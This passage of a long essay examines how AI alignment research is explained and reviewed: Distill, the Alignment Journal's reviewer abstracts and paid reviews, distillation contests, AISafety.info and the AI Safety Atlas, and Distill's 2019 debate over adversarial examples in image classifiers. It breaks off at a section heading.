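The Distill editors expected most work of this kind to appear on its authors' own websites. They left the template for Distill-style pages open to anyone, and pointed to David Ha and his collaborators, who had used it to publish an article on a dedicated website. Such a site can also give authors from several institutions a neutral place to publish, which was one of the ways the journal had been useful.

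Anthropic's interpretability researchers, including Olah, also publish their own work on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website of long, illustrated articles about what happens inside language models. It follows an earlier series in Distill about models that recognise images. The company employs the people who write and illustrate the articles, so the work doesn't depend on volunteers. They answer to no outside editor, which removes the conflict between mentoring and judging but also an independent check. One article, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), included comments and replications from researchers elsewhere, but the team chose whom to invite, so a critic they had never heard of could not have taken part in this way.

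Most of the evidence about Distill concerns its reach. Its editors reported many readers and positive informal comments, and suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who stayed silent. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who read a Distill article understood its subject better than people who read an ordinary paper about it.

### What the Alignment Journal will publish

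MacKinlay and Riedel, the managing editors of the new Alignment Journal, want to fill gaps left by the places that now publish alignment research. According to the journal's description of its plans, traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature, and machine-learning conferences rush their reviewers and put too much weight on short-term performance gains. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get a thorough expert review.

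The Alignment Journal asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. A submission might be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". If reviewers enforce that last condition, it could exclude the ambiguous claims that Frankenhuis and colleagues complained about. The journal also asks for more refutations of published results, counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea. This would give some critics a reason to publish. The researcher who left the finding about optimisers on Twitter felt that such a reason was missing.

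The journal's rules leave less room for distillation. The editors will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that isn't strictly new, but a paper must advance our principled understanding of intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Editors will reject surveys without deep synthesis before review. An introduction that reworks a difficult theory with better notation might qualify, but one that only makes the theory easier to follow probably would not. The journal has no plans for interactive content, which its organisers think would take too much effort for a modest benefit.

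Every submission must already be a preprint, unless it is a type of paper that the usual repositories refuse. Forum posts don't qualify, so someone would first have to rewrite the long introduction to infra-Bayesianism as a paper. Vanessa Kosoy, who is on the editorial board, would be qualified to edit it.

The Alignment Journal's eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions and usually recruit another researcher, called an action editor, to run each paper's review. Seven senior researchers, including Paul Christiano, advise the journal but don't handle papers. One of these advisers may also serve as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors. The journal operates under Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind the PIBBSS research fellowship, and expects to become an independent non-profit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year, with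 additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research.

### Reviewer abstracts

A reviewer abstract is a short public summary of a paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats, written by a reviewer instead of the author. The Alignment Journal now calls it a review summary. Reviewers at most journals write several pages that readers never see, and the only public result is that the paper appeared. The Alignment Journal considers this a waste of expert time. But publishing the whole discussion makes people more defensive and leaves readers to work through disagreements that the parties later settled.

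The editor picks one reviewer and suggests a length of 150 to 500 words. The reviewer can draw on everything written during the review. Under the instructions, the reviewer should describe each deficiency rather than just call something weak, so that readers can judge for themselves. The reviewer should also explain how the paper relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. Authors can ask for changes. If the reviewer and editors refuse, the authors can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing.

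The organisers tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, and released three examples. One paper modelled an AI system that divides a fixed capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. In this model, general capabilities emerge abruptly once the system reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained this in plainer terms and pointed out that the paper did not address why so many general circuits suddenly appear. Saurous added that the model leaves out training and that nobody knows which parameter values are reasonable.

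The second paper, by Demski, was about updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. Demski gave conditions under which an agent using the theory would never prefer to rewrite itself. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warned that the proofs rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Herrmann also noted, as Demski had acknowledged, that Demski's way of distinguishing these copies suits updateless theories better than their rivals. In the third example, an anonymous reviewer called the main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one.

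A critic who reads Herrmann's paragraph knows which assumptions to examine first. If that cuts the checking time from ten hours to three, as in the earlier example of the 200 possible critics, it could keep people from giving up. The abstract could also make readers less curious about what it leaves out. Saurous and Herrmann nearly meet the definition of a capable critic themselves, because each restated the claim and identified specific weaknesses, and the author had a chance to dispute what they wrote.

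Readers will mostly learn about limitations from reviewer abstracts, and rarely about outright mistakes. If a reviewer finds a false step in a proof, the author will normally correct it before publication or the editor will reject the paper. Reviewer abstracts cover only accepted papers, so the most serious faults may stay private. The journal plans to list papers while they are under review, so outsiders will be able to infer that a paper was not published, but not why. Its preprint will still be online. Under the tentative rules, reviewers may post a version of their own comments elsewhere, which would help if they did.

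Authors also have some influence over what the public reads. The Alignment Journal organisers feared quarrels over the wording at ODYSSEY but reported very little conflict. The criticisms may have been accurate enough for authors to accept, or reviewers may have kept them mild to avoid an argument. Comparing reviewers' first reports with the published abstracts would help show which.

### Paying reviewers

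Paying reviewers would attach a reward to reading a difficult paper closely. The Alignment Journal expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and about $3,000 per paper, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that it estimates a typical American research paper costs to produce. It gave this schedule as a possible starting point:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base payment | $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices |
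| Excellent review | Doubles the base payment |
| Early review | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $300 |

For a 20-page paper, a standard review submitted a week early would earn $600. An excellent review submitted two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the reviewer abstract.

The organisers justify paying by the page by arguing that the work needed for a review of a given quality is roughly proportional to the paper's length. Research debt is a reason to doubt this. A standard reviewer would earn $300 for checking ten pages of dense mathematics, or $7.50 an hour if the work took 40 hours, and $900 for checking forty well-explained pages, or $90 an hour if it took 10. The organisers say that payment could also depend on a paper's difficulty, which would help reviewers of the dense paper. But the clear paper would still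 cost the journal more, and the organisers accept that the scheme will encourage editors to prefer short papers. Adding ten pages of worked examples would raise the cost of each standard review by $200, even if the examples made the paper easier to review.

ODYSSEY offered simpler payments of $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond after the conference. The organisers could not tell whether the first reports were prompt because of the money or the conference deadline. They had not yet paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

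The schedule rewards fault-finding only indirectly, through the editor's opinion of which reviews are excellent. Paying for each fault would encourage long lists of doubtful objections. The organisers also expect problems such as disputes over quality ratings and suspicion that editors are rewarding friends. Some people, including many government researchers and foreign students on certain visas, can't accept the money and can only have it donated to charity.

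### Finding people who can review

Money won't help if nobody is competent to review. One commenter on *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI alignment review*, an earlier appeal for reviewers, complained that much alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. The commenter doubted that a review process would fix this, because the reviewers would need to reason better than the authors, which seemed unlikely.

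A reviewer doesn't have to be better than the author at everything. A specialist in probability might find a mistake in one lemma without being able to write the rest of the paper. In a proposal that the Alignment Journal discusses, Allen-Zhu and Xu rank four tasks from hardest to easiest: writing a paper, reviewing it, checking somebody else's review, and judging a dispute in which both sides present their arguments. If they are right, more people could criticize a paper than could write one. The commenter's objection still applies to conceptual arguments, where the reviewer's assumptions may be as doubtful as the author's.

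The Alignment Journal plans to look for reviewers beyond the usual circle. It lists papers under review on its website so that researchers can nominate themselves or others, as *SciPost Physics* already does, and editors then assess the candidates' expertise. Volunteers will probably care about the paper, and the Distill editors thought that caring made reviewers work harder. Volunteers may also admire or oppose the paper. Authors can suggest reviewers too, but editors will typically invite at most one of those suggested.

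The reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default, and they can sign the reviewer abstract. A junior researcher can therefore object to a famous author's argument anonymously and still get public credit for the review later, but only if the paper is accepted. Before filing a first report, a reviewer can ask the author for clarification. The organisers hope that few will need to, since such a question suggests that the paper is badly presented. A record of these questions would be a useful measure of research debt, because it would show where qualified readers got stuck.

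### AI tools at the journal

The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use language models freely, and its organisers want to build tools they could not easily set up themselves. The first priority is a system that looks for significant errors in new submissions before reviewers see them, concentrating on problems an editor can check. If the system proves accurate, the journal might return a flagged paper automatically and ask the author to consider the criticism. Authors would then have to deal with any false alarms, which the organisers think is justified only if the flagged problems are consistently real and serious.

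A second tool will suggest reviewers. A language model can connect an idea in alignment with the same idea under another name in economics or physics, and an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds. The tool could enlarge the pool of critics by finding people who have the right skills but have never read about alignment.

The journal may also buy detailed reports from commercial AI reviewing services, at around $30 each. Reviewers would see the AI's report only after submitting their own, so it could not shape their first impression. This sensible precaution would also create a record of what each reviewer noticed without that report, although some may already have consulted a chatbot. Later, the organisers may give reviewers private comments on their draft reviews, as ICLR did in 2025, after an editor has checked the comments.

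The best field evidence the Alignment Journal cites comes from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review with no score. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine aspects of quality, with one of the largest gaps in detecting technical errors. Of the reviewers, 46.6% thought the AI had caught concerns that humans would struggle to catch, 49.4% thought it had missed things that humans would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. Because the survey measured opinions rather than confirmed errors, it can't show how many more faults the AI found. The AI was weakest at judging a paper's novelty and importance, which a reviewer abstract is supposed to help readers judge.

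### Which of Distill's problems remain

The organisers know Distill's history and call its post-mortem "well taken". Their design removes some of its problems by not attempting the same work:

| Problem at Distill | What the Alignment Journal does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editors spent 50 hours or more improving some articles | Leaves the explaining to authors, apart from a short reviewer abstract | Authors who explain badly get little help |
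| Volunteers burned out | Pays reviewers and has operations and software staff | It planned not to pay editors |
| Editors judged authors they had mentored | Does not make editors mentors | Nobody else has taken on the mentoring |
| Editors published in their own journal | Has a board for appeals and provides for an ombudsman | In a small field, editors will want to submit papers |
| Few people could make interactive articles | Accepts ordinary manuscripts | Few people can review some kinds of alignment work |
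| Review became slow | Pays a bonus for early reports | Later replies were slow at ODYSSEY |
| Journal status did not earn authors much credit | Offers permanent, citable publication | Distill offered this too |

The last row is the most awkward for the new journal. Its organisers still expect a journal's approval to matter, since they want to give awards for good work and make the best alignment results visible to funders and researchers elsewhere. That expectation may be more realistic than it was for Distill, which asked universities to value an unfamiliar kind of publication. The Alignment Journal will mostly publish theorems and arguments in a form that universities already recognise. Authors also take a risk, because they cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference later.

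The two journals also require very different amounts of explanation. A Distill article could replace the original paper for many readers and might take months to make. A 500-word reviewer abstract can help somebody decide whether to read a proof, but it won't teach them the measure theory they need to follow it. The new journal does little for readers who give up because the full argument takes 40 hours to understand, unless its reviewers persuade authors to rewrite.

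### The first submissions

When submissions opened on 22 October 2026, the Alignment Journal's homepage listed four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One paper shows that certain guarantees about capable agents still hold without two of the assumptions in an earlier theorem. Another studies when a panel of AI reviewers can be trusted even though its members may be misaligned. A third examines when optimising for an imperfect copy of human values leads to catastrophe.

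The fourth, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, examines methods for controlling a superintelligent AI, concentrating on their limitations. It both synthesizes and criticizes other people's work. It had two of its three reviewers, more than any other paper, which may be due to interest in the subject or just the order in which the papers arrived.

The journal has therefore produced no results of its own on any of the five outcome levels. The three ODYSSEY examples show that reviewers can turn a confidential discussion into published criticism, but the organisers picked them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this works. It is also unclear how many outside readers saw them, and whether any of those readers then found a fault themselves.

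Changed claims should be easier to study at the Alignment Journal than at most journals, because every paper starts as a public preprint. Readers could compare the preprint with the published version and count the conclusions that the author narrowed or withdrew. Connecting those changes to particular criticisms would require access to the confidential discussion. The journal plans to publish aggregated data about its process, which could include the number of claims that authors changed because a reviewer found a fault.

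## The call for distillers, the contests and the explainer projects

The Alignment Journal leaves most of the explaining to authors. Four years before it opened, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that other people do it for them. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), he complained that many technical alignment researchers are mediocre or worse at writing up their ideas, and that even the good ones lose time to it. One of his own posts, which argued that two ways of defining an abstraction are equivalent, appeared about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics, because a decent explanation took so much work. He didn't think the explanation was very good, and he still had no post that explained well why the result was interesting.

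### Two kinds of distiller

Independent distillers explain other people's published research without their help. Wentworth wanted them to say what the work is for, invent new examples and find the simple story behind a mathematical argument. He gave the example of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, although Miles aims at a more general audience than Wentworth had in mind.

An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their ideas. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see more of their reasons. Some of those reasons might otherwise stay in the conversations and private documents that Garfinkel complained about. Distillation might also speed up the research, since a good example can help the researchers too. Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up some of Evan Hubinger's and Paul Christiano's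 ideas. Wentworth believed that Xu did this to prepare for his own research. Wentworth expected many others to take the same route, but thought that people who specialised in distillation would end up better at distilling.

The hard part for independent distillers is coming up with the examples and the story. Adjunct distillers first have to find somebody to work with, and Wentworth advised them to just ask, which he said works surprisingly well. Both kinds of distiller do most of the work of making the research understandable, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to make much effort. Olah and Carter call this work interpretive labour.

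Looking for an example can help a distiller find a mistake in a paper, though Wentworth did not list finding mistakes among the benefits of distillation or the skills it requires. Suppose a paper claims that whenever two distant thermometers agree, both are responding to the weather. A distiller looking for an everyday example might think of two thermometers at opposite ends of a heated warehouse, which agree because of the heating, and realise that the claim is false.

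An independent distiller can publish that counterexample. An adjunct will probably mention it to the researcher, who corrects the paper before outsiders read it. That correction would count as a changed claim, the highest of the five outcome levels, but there would be no public record of it. The adjunct also depends on the researcher for work, so they have a reason to be tactful about faults and perhaps to overlook small ones.

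### Dilution as well as distillation

LessWrong's moderators promoted the post to the site's readers, and one of them suggested that newcomers start by improving the site's wiki pages on AI. Another commenter noticed that Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator had recently advertised a job that looked like that of an adjunct distiller for infra-Bayesianism, without using that term.

One researcher offered to pay distillers but disliked the name. This researcher could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers could not follow because each step was too large or relied on knowledge they lacked. These readers needed "dilution", meaning more text with smaller steps. Reducing fifty pages to three is therefore only one way to save readers time. Spreading a three-sentence argument over ten pages might make it easier to follow and to check.

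### The student contest at Berkeley

Later in April 2022, *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) announced the AI Safety Distillation Contest. A student group at the University of California, Berkeley ran it. The group was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Students at any university could enter. They had to pick a piece of alignment research, explain it more clearly and add a new example or application. If the research tried to solve a problem, they could also suggest another solution.

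The recommended texts included a technical report on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, and debates about inner and outer alignment. Students could choose something else, but the judges might decide that it was not "convoluted enough" to need distilling. The organiser counted the following:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People who filled in a form to express interest | 165 |
| Distinct submissions | 48, from 26 universities |
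| Submissions that both of their judges rated above average | 19 |
| Cash prizes | 17 |
| Honourable mentions | 3 |

The announced first and second prizes were $2,500 and $1,250, and six awards of $500 and nine of $250 bring the total to $9,000. One of the $500 awards went to a submission with a wrongly recorded score. The organiser spent about 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and other people spent roughly 70 on advertising, fundraising and judging. The total of 130 to 150 hours is about three per distinct submission, excluding the time the students spent writing.

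The organiser advertised the contest most heavily at Berkeley, where he or she hired two part-time helpers, but only 30 of the 165 people who expressed interest and five of the 48 submissions came from there. Many of the people from elsewhere had heard of the contest through an AI safety group or online, so they may have been keener to begin with. At Berkeley, flyers worked well, but a stall on campus shortly before final exams attracted nobody.

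### What the judges rewarded

Two of the five judges, all of whom worked on alignment, scored each submission. Some judges are more generous than others, so the organiser divided every score by that judge's average. A 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. The organiser then ranked the 19 submissions that both judges had rated above average and added each one's two places together, so a submission in third and eighth place (a total of 11) would beat one in first and twelfth (13).

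The rule favours work that both judges like. An entry that claimed to have found a mistake in a well-known paper might well have impressed one judge and left the other unconvinced. The organiser did look separately at submissions the judges disagreed on, in case any deserved a prize.

The scoring form covered depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Judges also gave an overall impression and could add points for an "X-factor", an unusual strength that the other criteria missed. The announcement had also listed rigour, but it is absent from the organiser's later account of the form. There was no separate criterion for finding faults in the source, though a student who found one might have gained points for understanding, originality or X-factor. An entry that smoothly explained a false step could still have done well on clarity, concision and accessibility.

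Before the contest, a commenter worried that students could easily write distillations that seemed good but contained subtle misunderstandings. The organiser replied that at least one judge would probably work on alignment full time. Another commenter thought that someone who had spent about 40 hours reading and discussing AI safety could judge the students' understanding and rigour reasonably well. This estimate seems optimistic, given how many planted errors the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed. The researchers whose work the students explained could have checked the entries for misunderstandings, but the published scoring process did not include this.

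The winning entry, by Adam Khoja of Berkeley, explained Wentworth's research programme on selection theorems, which are results about what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. After the contest, the organiser asked Wentworth for feedback. Wentworth was well placed to judge whether the explanation was accurate, but the published feedback was about Khoja's ability, which was described as about right for SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers under experienced mentors.

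### Recruitment and talent-spotting

The verdict on Khoja fit the contest's main purpose. The announcement put recruiting computer science students first, then getting students who already knew about alignment more involved, and finally useful distillations, which it qualified with "potentially". One commenter argued that even several distillations of the same text would be worthwhile, because writing them would get students thinking about alignment and show which students were promising.

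By this standard, the contest had some success. Most of the Berkeley submissions came from people new to the group, and a couple of those students later joined its reading groups or social events. Other people asked the organiser for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. The organiser thought the time was well spent if it brought a few people into AI safety who would not otherwise have joined the field.

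The results appeared in July 2022, about two months after the deadline, which was too early to know anything about the winners' careers. The organiser planned to send a feedback form to other universities, but no follow-up of the 17 winners seems to be public. Even if the winners later got impressive jobs, that would be little proof that the contest helped, since students who can explain a difficult paper well probably have good prospects anyway. It would be fairer to compare the winners with students who narrowly missed a prize, but there were too few of those students for the results to be reliable.

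There is even less information about readers. The organiser, who had not studied computer science, found the distillations helpful, and so did a couple of other people. The contest tested whether students understood the research well enough to explain it, but not whether people who read the winning entries understood the research or could criticise it.

### Other prizes and too many distillations

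Other 2022 contests had different aims. The AI Safety Arguments Competition, for example, rewarded persuasion, offering $20,000 for short arguments that AI safety is important. Organisers also started a course, the Distillation for Alignment Practicum, and SERI MATS included distillation in its training.

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, paid for distillations after they were published. He offered the researcher Lawrence Chan $3,000 for an overview of shard theory, an account of how training shapes an agent's values. Soares said he would look out for other skilled or insightful distillations and offer between $1,000 and $10,000 for those he liked. He warned people not to count on the money, because he would notice such work haphazardly and choose arbitrarily.

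Prizes like this mostly go to people who would have written the distillation anyway. A student deciding whether to spend a month on one could not count on Soares seeing it. But he paid only for finished work that he thought was good, so his money did not encourage weak attempts as a contest might. He also told Chan how to improve the overview, for example by reducing each thesis to one sentence, which would force a writer to find the key ideas. A one-sentence thesis is also easier to criticize, provided the writer keeps the qualifiers.

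In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2022, one reviewer of *Call For Distillers* was disappointed with what had followed it. Some of the resulting distillations were great, but many were so mediocre that the reviewer had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. People had often written them to learn a subject, which the reviewer considered reasonable and had recommended in the past, but most of the writers were not yet skilled, and together they had lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Contests and training exercises had mostly produced distillations rather than the distillers Wentworth had asked for.

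This was one reader's impression, and nobody seems to have measured the quality of distillations before and after the exercises. Readers could be worse off even if the exercises produced some good work. As a hypothetical example, if people used to publish ten distillations a year, eight of them good, and exercises added forty more, eight of them good, the number of good distillations would double to 16. But only about a third of all distillations would now be good, so a reader would have to open about three to find a good one, whereas before the exercises the first was usually good enough.

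A contest can limit this damage because its judges read every entry, and a list of 17 winners wastes less of a reader's time than 48 separate posts. Students can also learn by writing a distillation that only their teacher reads, though the chance of a public audience may help motivate them.

### Rob Miles's videos and AISafety.info

Miles explains technical results and arguments on YouTube, and Wentworth thought the videos had been useful even to people in the field. Miles also started AISafety.info, a website of questions and answers about existential risk from AI, with a chatbot named Stampy. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 grant request on the funding website Manifund, describes the team's method. People write answers to the most common questions, including replies to objections. For unusual questions, the chatbot searches the alignment literature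 and summarises what it finds, with citations. The team had received about $100,000 from two funders to pay writers.

*Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* (2023) offered at least five "distillation fellows" $2,500 a month to write and edit answers full time for three months. The organisers chose the fellows largely through a three-day writing event in June, giving credit for helping other writers as well as for good articles. They offered $2,200 in prizes, including $200 for one serious entry chosen at random. In *Join AISafety.info's Writing and Editing Hackathon*, Siao (2023) announced a second event in August and told readers they did not need much technical knowledge. *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon* (2023) advertised a third event in October, which also counted towards future fellowships.

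Olah and Carter believed that a field could not leave distillation to non-experts, but AISafety.info let newcomers write and relied on others to correct them, with Miles in charge of quality control. In a draft guide given to participants in June, AISafety.info told them to discuss their articles on Discord, a chat service, and to ask for a reviewer once they had received plenty of feedback and were highly confident. They could use a language model for a first draft only if they said so, took responsibility for anything it made up and knew the subject well enough to notice.

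This might work for basic questions, where many people know the right answer. It is riskier for technical research, because a newcomer and a well-read editor may share a misunderstanding. The team seems to have recognised this risk. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, which announced a trial opening of the site with 280 answers, particularly asked experts for suggestions on their own subjects. LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* dates it to 5 October 2023.

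A critic with the usual objection to the paperclip example can read the site's reply and move on to a better objection. But a confident three-paragraph reply may also persuade a newcomer to drop a sound objection. In its funding request, the team admitted that common views in AI safety might be wrong or badly conceptualised, in which case the site would help to spread them.

The website has had money problems since then. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info, the team wrote that the project was "about to die". It had cut its spending from $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was trying to raise $40,000. The page showed $395 in donations, enough for about two days at the lower rate. Alignment Research Feed, which collects new writing on alignment, lists an answer from the site about representation theorems dated 26 February 2026, so the site did continue, at least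 for a time.

### The AI Safety Atlas

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook for students and future researchers. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) produces it, and its main author, who goes by Markov, was once a distillation fellow at AISafety.info. In an early funding proposal on Manifund, the team cited research debt and Wentworth's call. It also criticised the best-known introductory course, AI Safety Fundamentals, for giving students a list of links to blog posts and papers. Each reading assumed background that newcomers lacked, so they followed its links to other posts, which had links of their own.

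Markov had noticed that about half the participants in these courses left by the fourth week. Groups that began with 10 to 12 people often ended with two or three regular attendees. Participants most often complained that they could not keep up or that the readings took much longer than advertised. A distillation would need to reach the people who drop out for these reasons. But Markov's figures come from personal experience of a few groups, and people give up voluntary courses for many other reasons.

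The Atlas puts the material in one sequence with several levels of detail. Each chapter has a one-page summary, each section has a one-paragraph summary, and proofs and algorithms go in appendices, so a reader with little time can stop at the summary while a critic goes on to the details. The team also tries to sort out overlapping terms, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming", because they had seen established researchers from different disciplines waste time in discussions by describing the same idea in different words.

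Distill influenced the Atlas team's website, and the team hoped that a more formal publication would let other people cite their work and give them academic credit. By then, Distill's editors no longer believed this would work. The Atlas team also believed that researchers get less credit for distillation than for research, so they expected the system they hoped to change to work against them.

Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a proposal from early 2025, described nine chapters totalling more than 600 pages and only one full-time worker. A proper update to one section took at least 20 hours. At three to five sections a chapter, a full revision would take 540 to 900 hours, which would be worthwhile if it saved 1,000 students an hour each. The team could not keep up with new research by hand and had begun using AI to analyse hundreds of sources at a time. This could make the text more complete,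 but could also introduce overstated claims like those Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries by language models. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists the project as active.

### Arbital

Arbital was an earlier attempt to build a website for explaining mathematics and alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed it with several colleagues in the mid-2010s. Its pages could list the ideas a reader needed to know first and offer alternative versions for people with different backgrounds, so a reader new to probability theory could take a longer route to the same idea than a statistician.

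Development of Arbital stopped after a few years. No public figures seem to exist for how many people read its alignment pages or what they learned.

### Counting visitors and counting critics

AISafety.info and the Atlas have published some figures about their audiences:

| Project | What the team counted or estimated | Figure | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info | Visitors over 30 days in 2023 | 15,000 | Reach |
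| AI Safety Atlas | Students in courses and programmes | More than 1,000 | Reach |
| AI Safety Atlas | Readers a year, by projection | 7,300 | Reach |
| AI Safety Atlas | Average ratings of older and newer chapters | 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5 | None |

Steven Kaas, who led the fellows at AISafety.info, gave the figure of 15,000 in a comment on Manifund and added that it was of little use for judging the longer term. The team had not yet promoted the site much. Around the same time, someone else asked how many people visited each month and how many then wanted to get involved. Team members replied that about 20,000 people a month visited across the site's various addresses, but did not answer the second question. Miles's videos have public view counts, but these also don't show what viewers did afterwards.

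The Atlas's student numbers come from the *Impact* page of its own website and mainly reflect enrolment. Markov had earlier listed 250 students a year at ML4Good, a series of training camps, about 100 at two French universities and 30 to 50 in Vancouver. If these courses lose people as fast as the ones Markov had seen, many of these students will never reach the later chapters. Certificates would give a better idea of how many finish. CeSIA says course providers commonly require students to attend 80% of the sessions, read the textbook and submit a final project, but the impact page does not report how many have met these requirements.

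The Atlas team asks readers to rate several aspects of each chapter, including how well they think they understood it. Its target was an average of 4.5 out of 5 for understanding and for willingness to recommend the text. The team had earlier reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred a draft of the Atlas to the materials of BlueDot, the organisation behind AI Safety Fundamentals, but did not say how many people answered. Readers' ratings help the team find confusing passages, but because of the easiness effect they can't establish that readers understood the text. A few test questions at the end of each chapter would be more informative.

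In one comment on the Atlas funding page, Alejandro Acelas criticized parts of a talk based on the chapter on AI risks, which he had watched while considering using material from the chapter at a training camp. He thought the talk was good but had two complaints about how it presented research on biological weapons. The talk described language models helping students plan how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, but left out that the plans contained many critical failures. It also described people who had managed to order material for the Spanish flu virus, but left out that a leading expert had advised them.

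Acelas sent his complaints to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, who encouraged him to post them publicly. His complaints meet most of the conditions for capable criticism, because he identified specific omissions that made the risk sound greater and told the people responsible. But the faults were in the Atlas's explanation, and he could spot them because he already knew about the original studies. His criticism shows why a distillation needs readers who know the source, but not that the Atlas helped anyone find a fault in alignment research.

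Segerie is also a critic of alignment research. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he attacked the usual reasons for studying what happens inside neural networks. He also wrote a list of problems with training models on human feedback, which he and others later turned into a paper. By the time of the first Atlas proposal, he had taught more than 200 students about AI safety. Explaining a method to students may have helped him see its weaknesses, or his doubts may have come first and shaped his teaching. Either way, the clearest link between explanation and criticism in these projects is that Segerie does both, as one might expect if explainers find more faults than their readers do.

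The Atlas team could look for the same link among readers with little extra work, since it already sorts requests for improvements by category. It could separate complaints that a passage is unclear from claims that it is wrong. For each confirmed error, it would record whether the error began in the Atlas or in the original research, and whether the reader knew about it before opening the book.

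## The 2019 debate in Distill over adversarial examples

The explainer projects were mainly meant to attract readers and recruits, and any criticism of the research was a by-product. In 2019, Distill's editors asked for criticism directly. They invited researchers to comment on a much-discussed paper about image classifiers, and published the comments as citable articles with the authors' replies. The authors then revised the paper to account for two critics' findings. The debate therefore reached the top two outcome levels, published criticism and a changed claim.

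### Patterns that people do not notice

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make an AI system get it wrong. In a typical case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat as a deer after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers had mostly treated these mistakes as defects with causes such as overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data) or the geometry of images with thousands of pixels. If so, better classifiers might eliminate them.

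In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and four colleagues, all at MIT, proposed another cause. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people overlook but that do help to tell cats from deer. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, so it learns to use any pattern that helps. Somebody who adds the faint deer pattern to a photograph of a cat can then change the classifier's answer without changing anything a person would notice.

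The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every image. The faint patterns are useful but not robust.

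### Training on labels that look wrong

The key experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train a classifier on the photographs with their correct labels.
2. Pick a new class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule. Under one such rule, which takes the next class on the list, every cat becomes a "deer" and every deer a "dog".
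3. Alter each photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to the new class.
4. Label the altered photograph with that class. To a person, the result looks like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.
5. Train a new classifier on these photographs and labels only.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% right after training with random classes and 43.7% with the fixed rule. A classifier trained normally got 95.3%, and guessing would get 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test because training photographs that look like cats are all labeled "deer", so a classifier that learned from visible features would call ordinary cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The MIT team concluded that the new classifier had learned the right answers from the faint patterns added in step 3.

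### How Distill organised the discussion

The paper appeared on 6 May 2019 and attracted attention at once. A journal club at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute was discussing it by 27 June (VanHoudnos, 2019, *Journal Club Discussion*). Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised Distill's debate, following a suggestion from Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on his blog. Some commentators were already working on the MIT results, and others were experts the editors approached. Olah edited the comments, and all sides could respond before the final version came out.

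Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) on 6 August. It contains six comments by six people. One person wrote two of the comments, and two people wrote another together. Each comment has its own title and permanent identifier. The discussion as a whole credits all twelve participants, including the MIT team, in alphabetical order.

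The editors reported that some commentators spent weeks repeating experiments and running new ones. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, doubted the results at first, but they independently rebuilt the wrong-label experiment and found that it worked. Nobody reported a failed replication. Goh and Nakkiran then found faults elsewhere in the paper.

### Nakkiran's "bugs"

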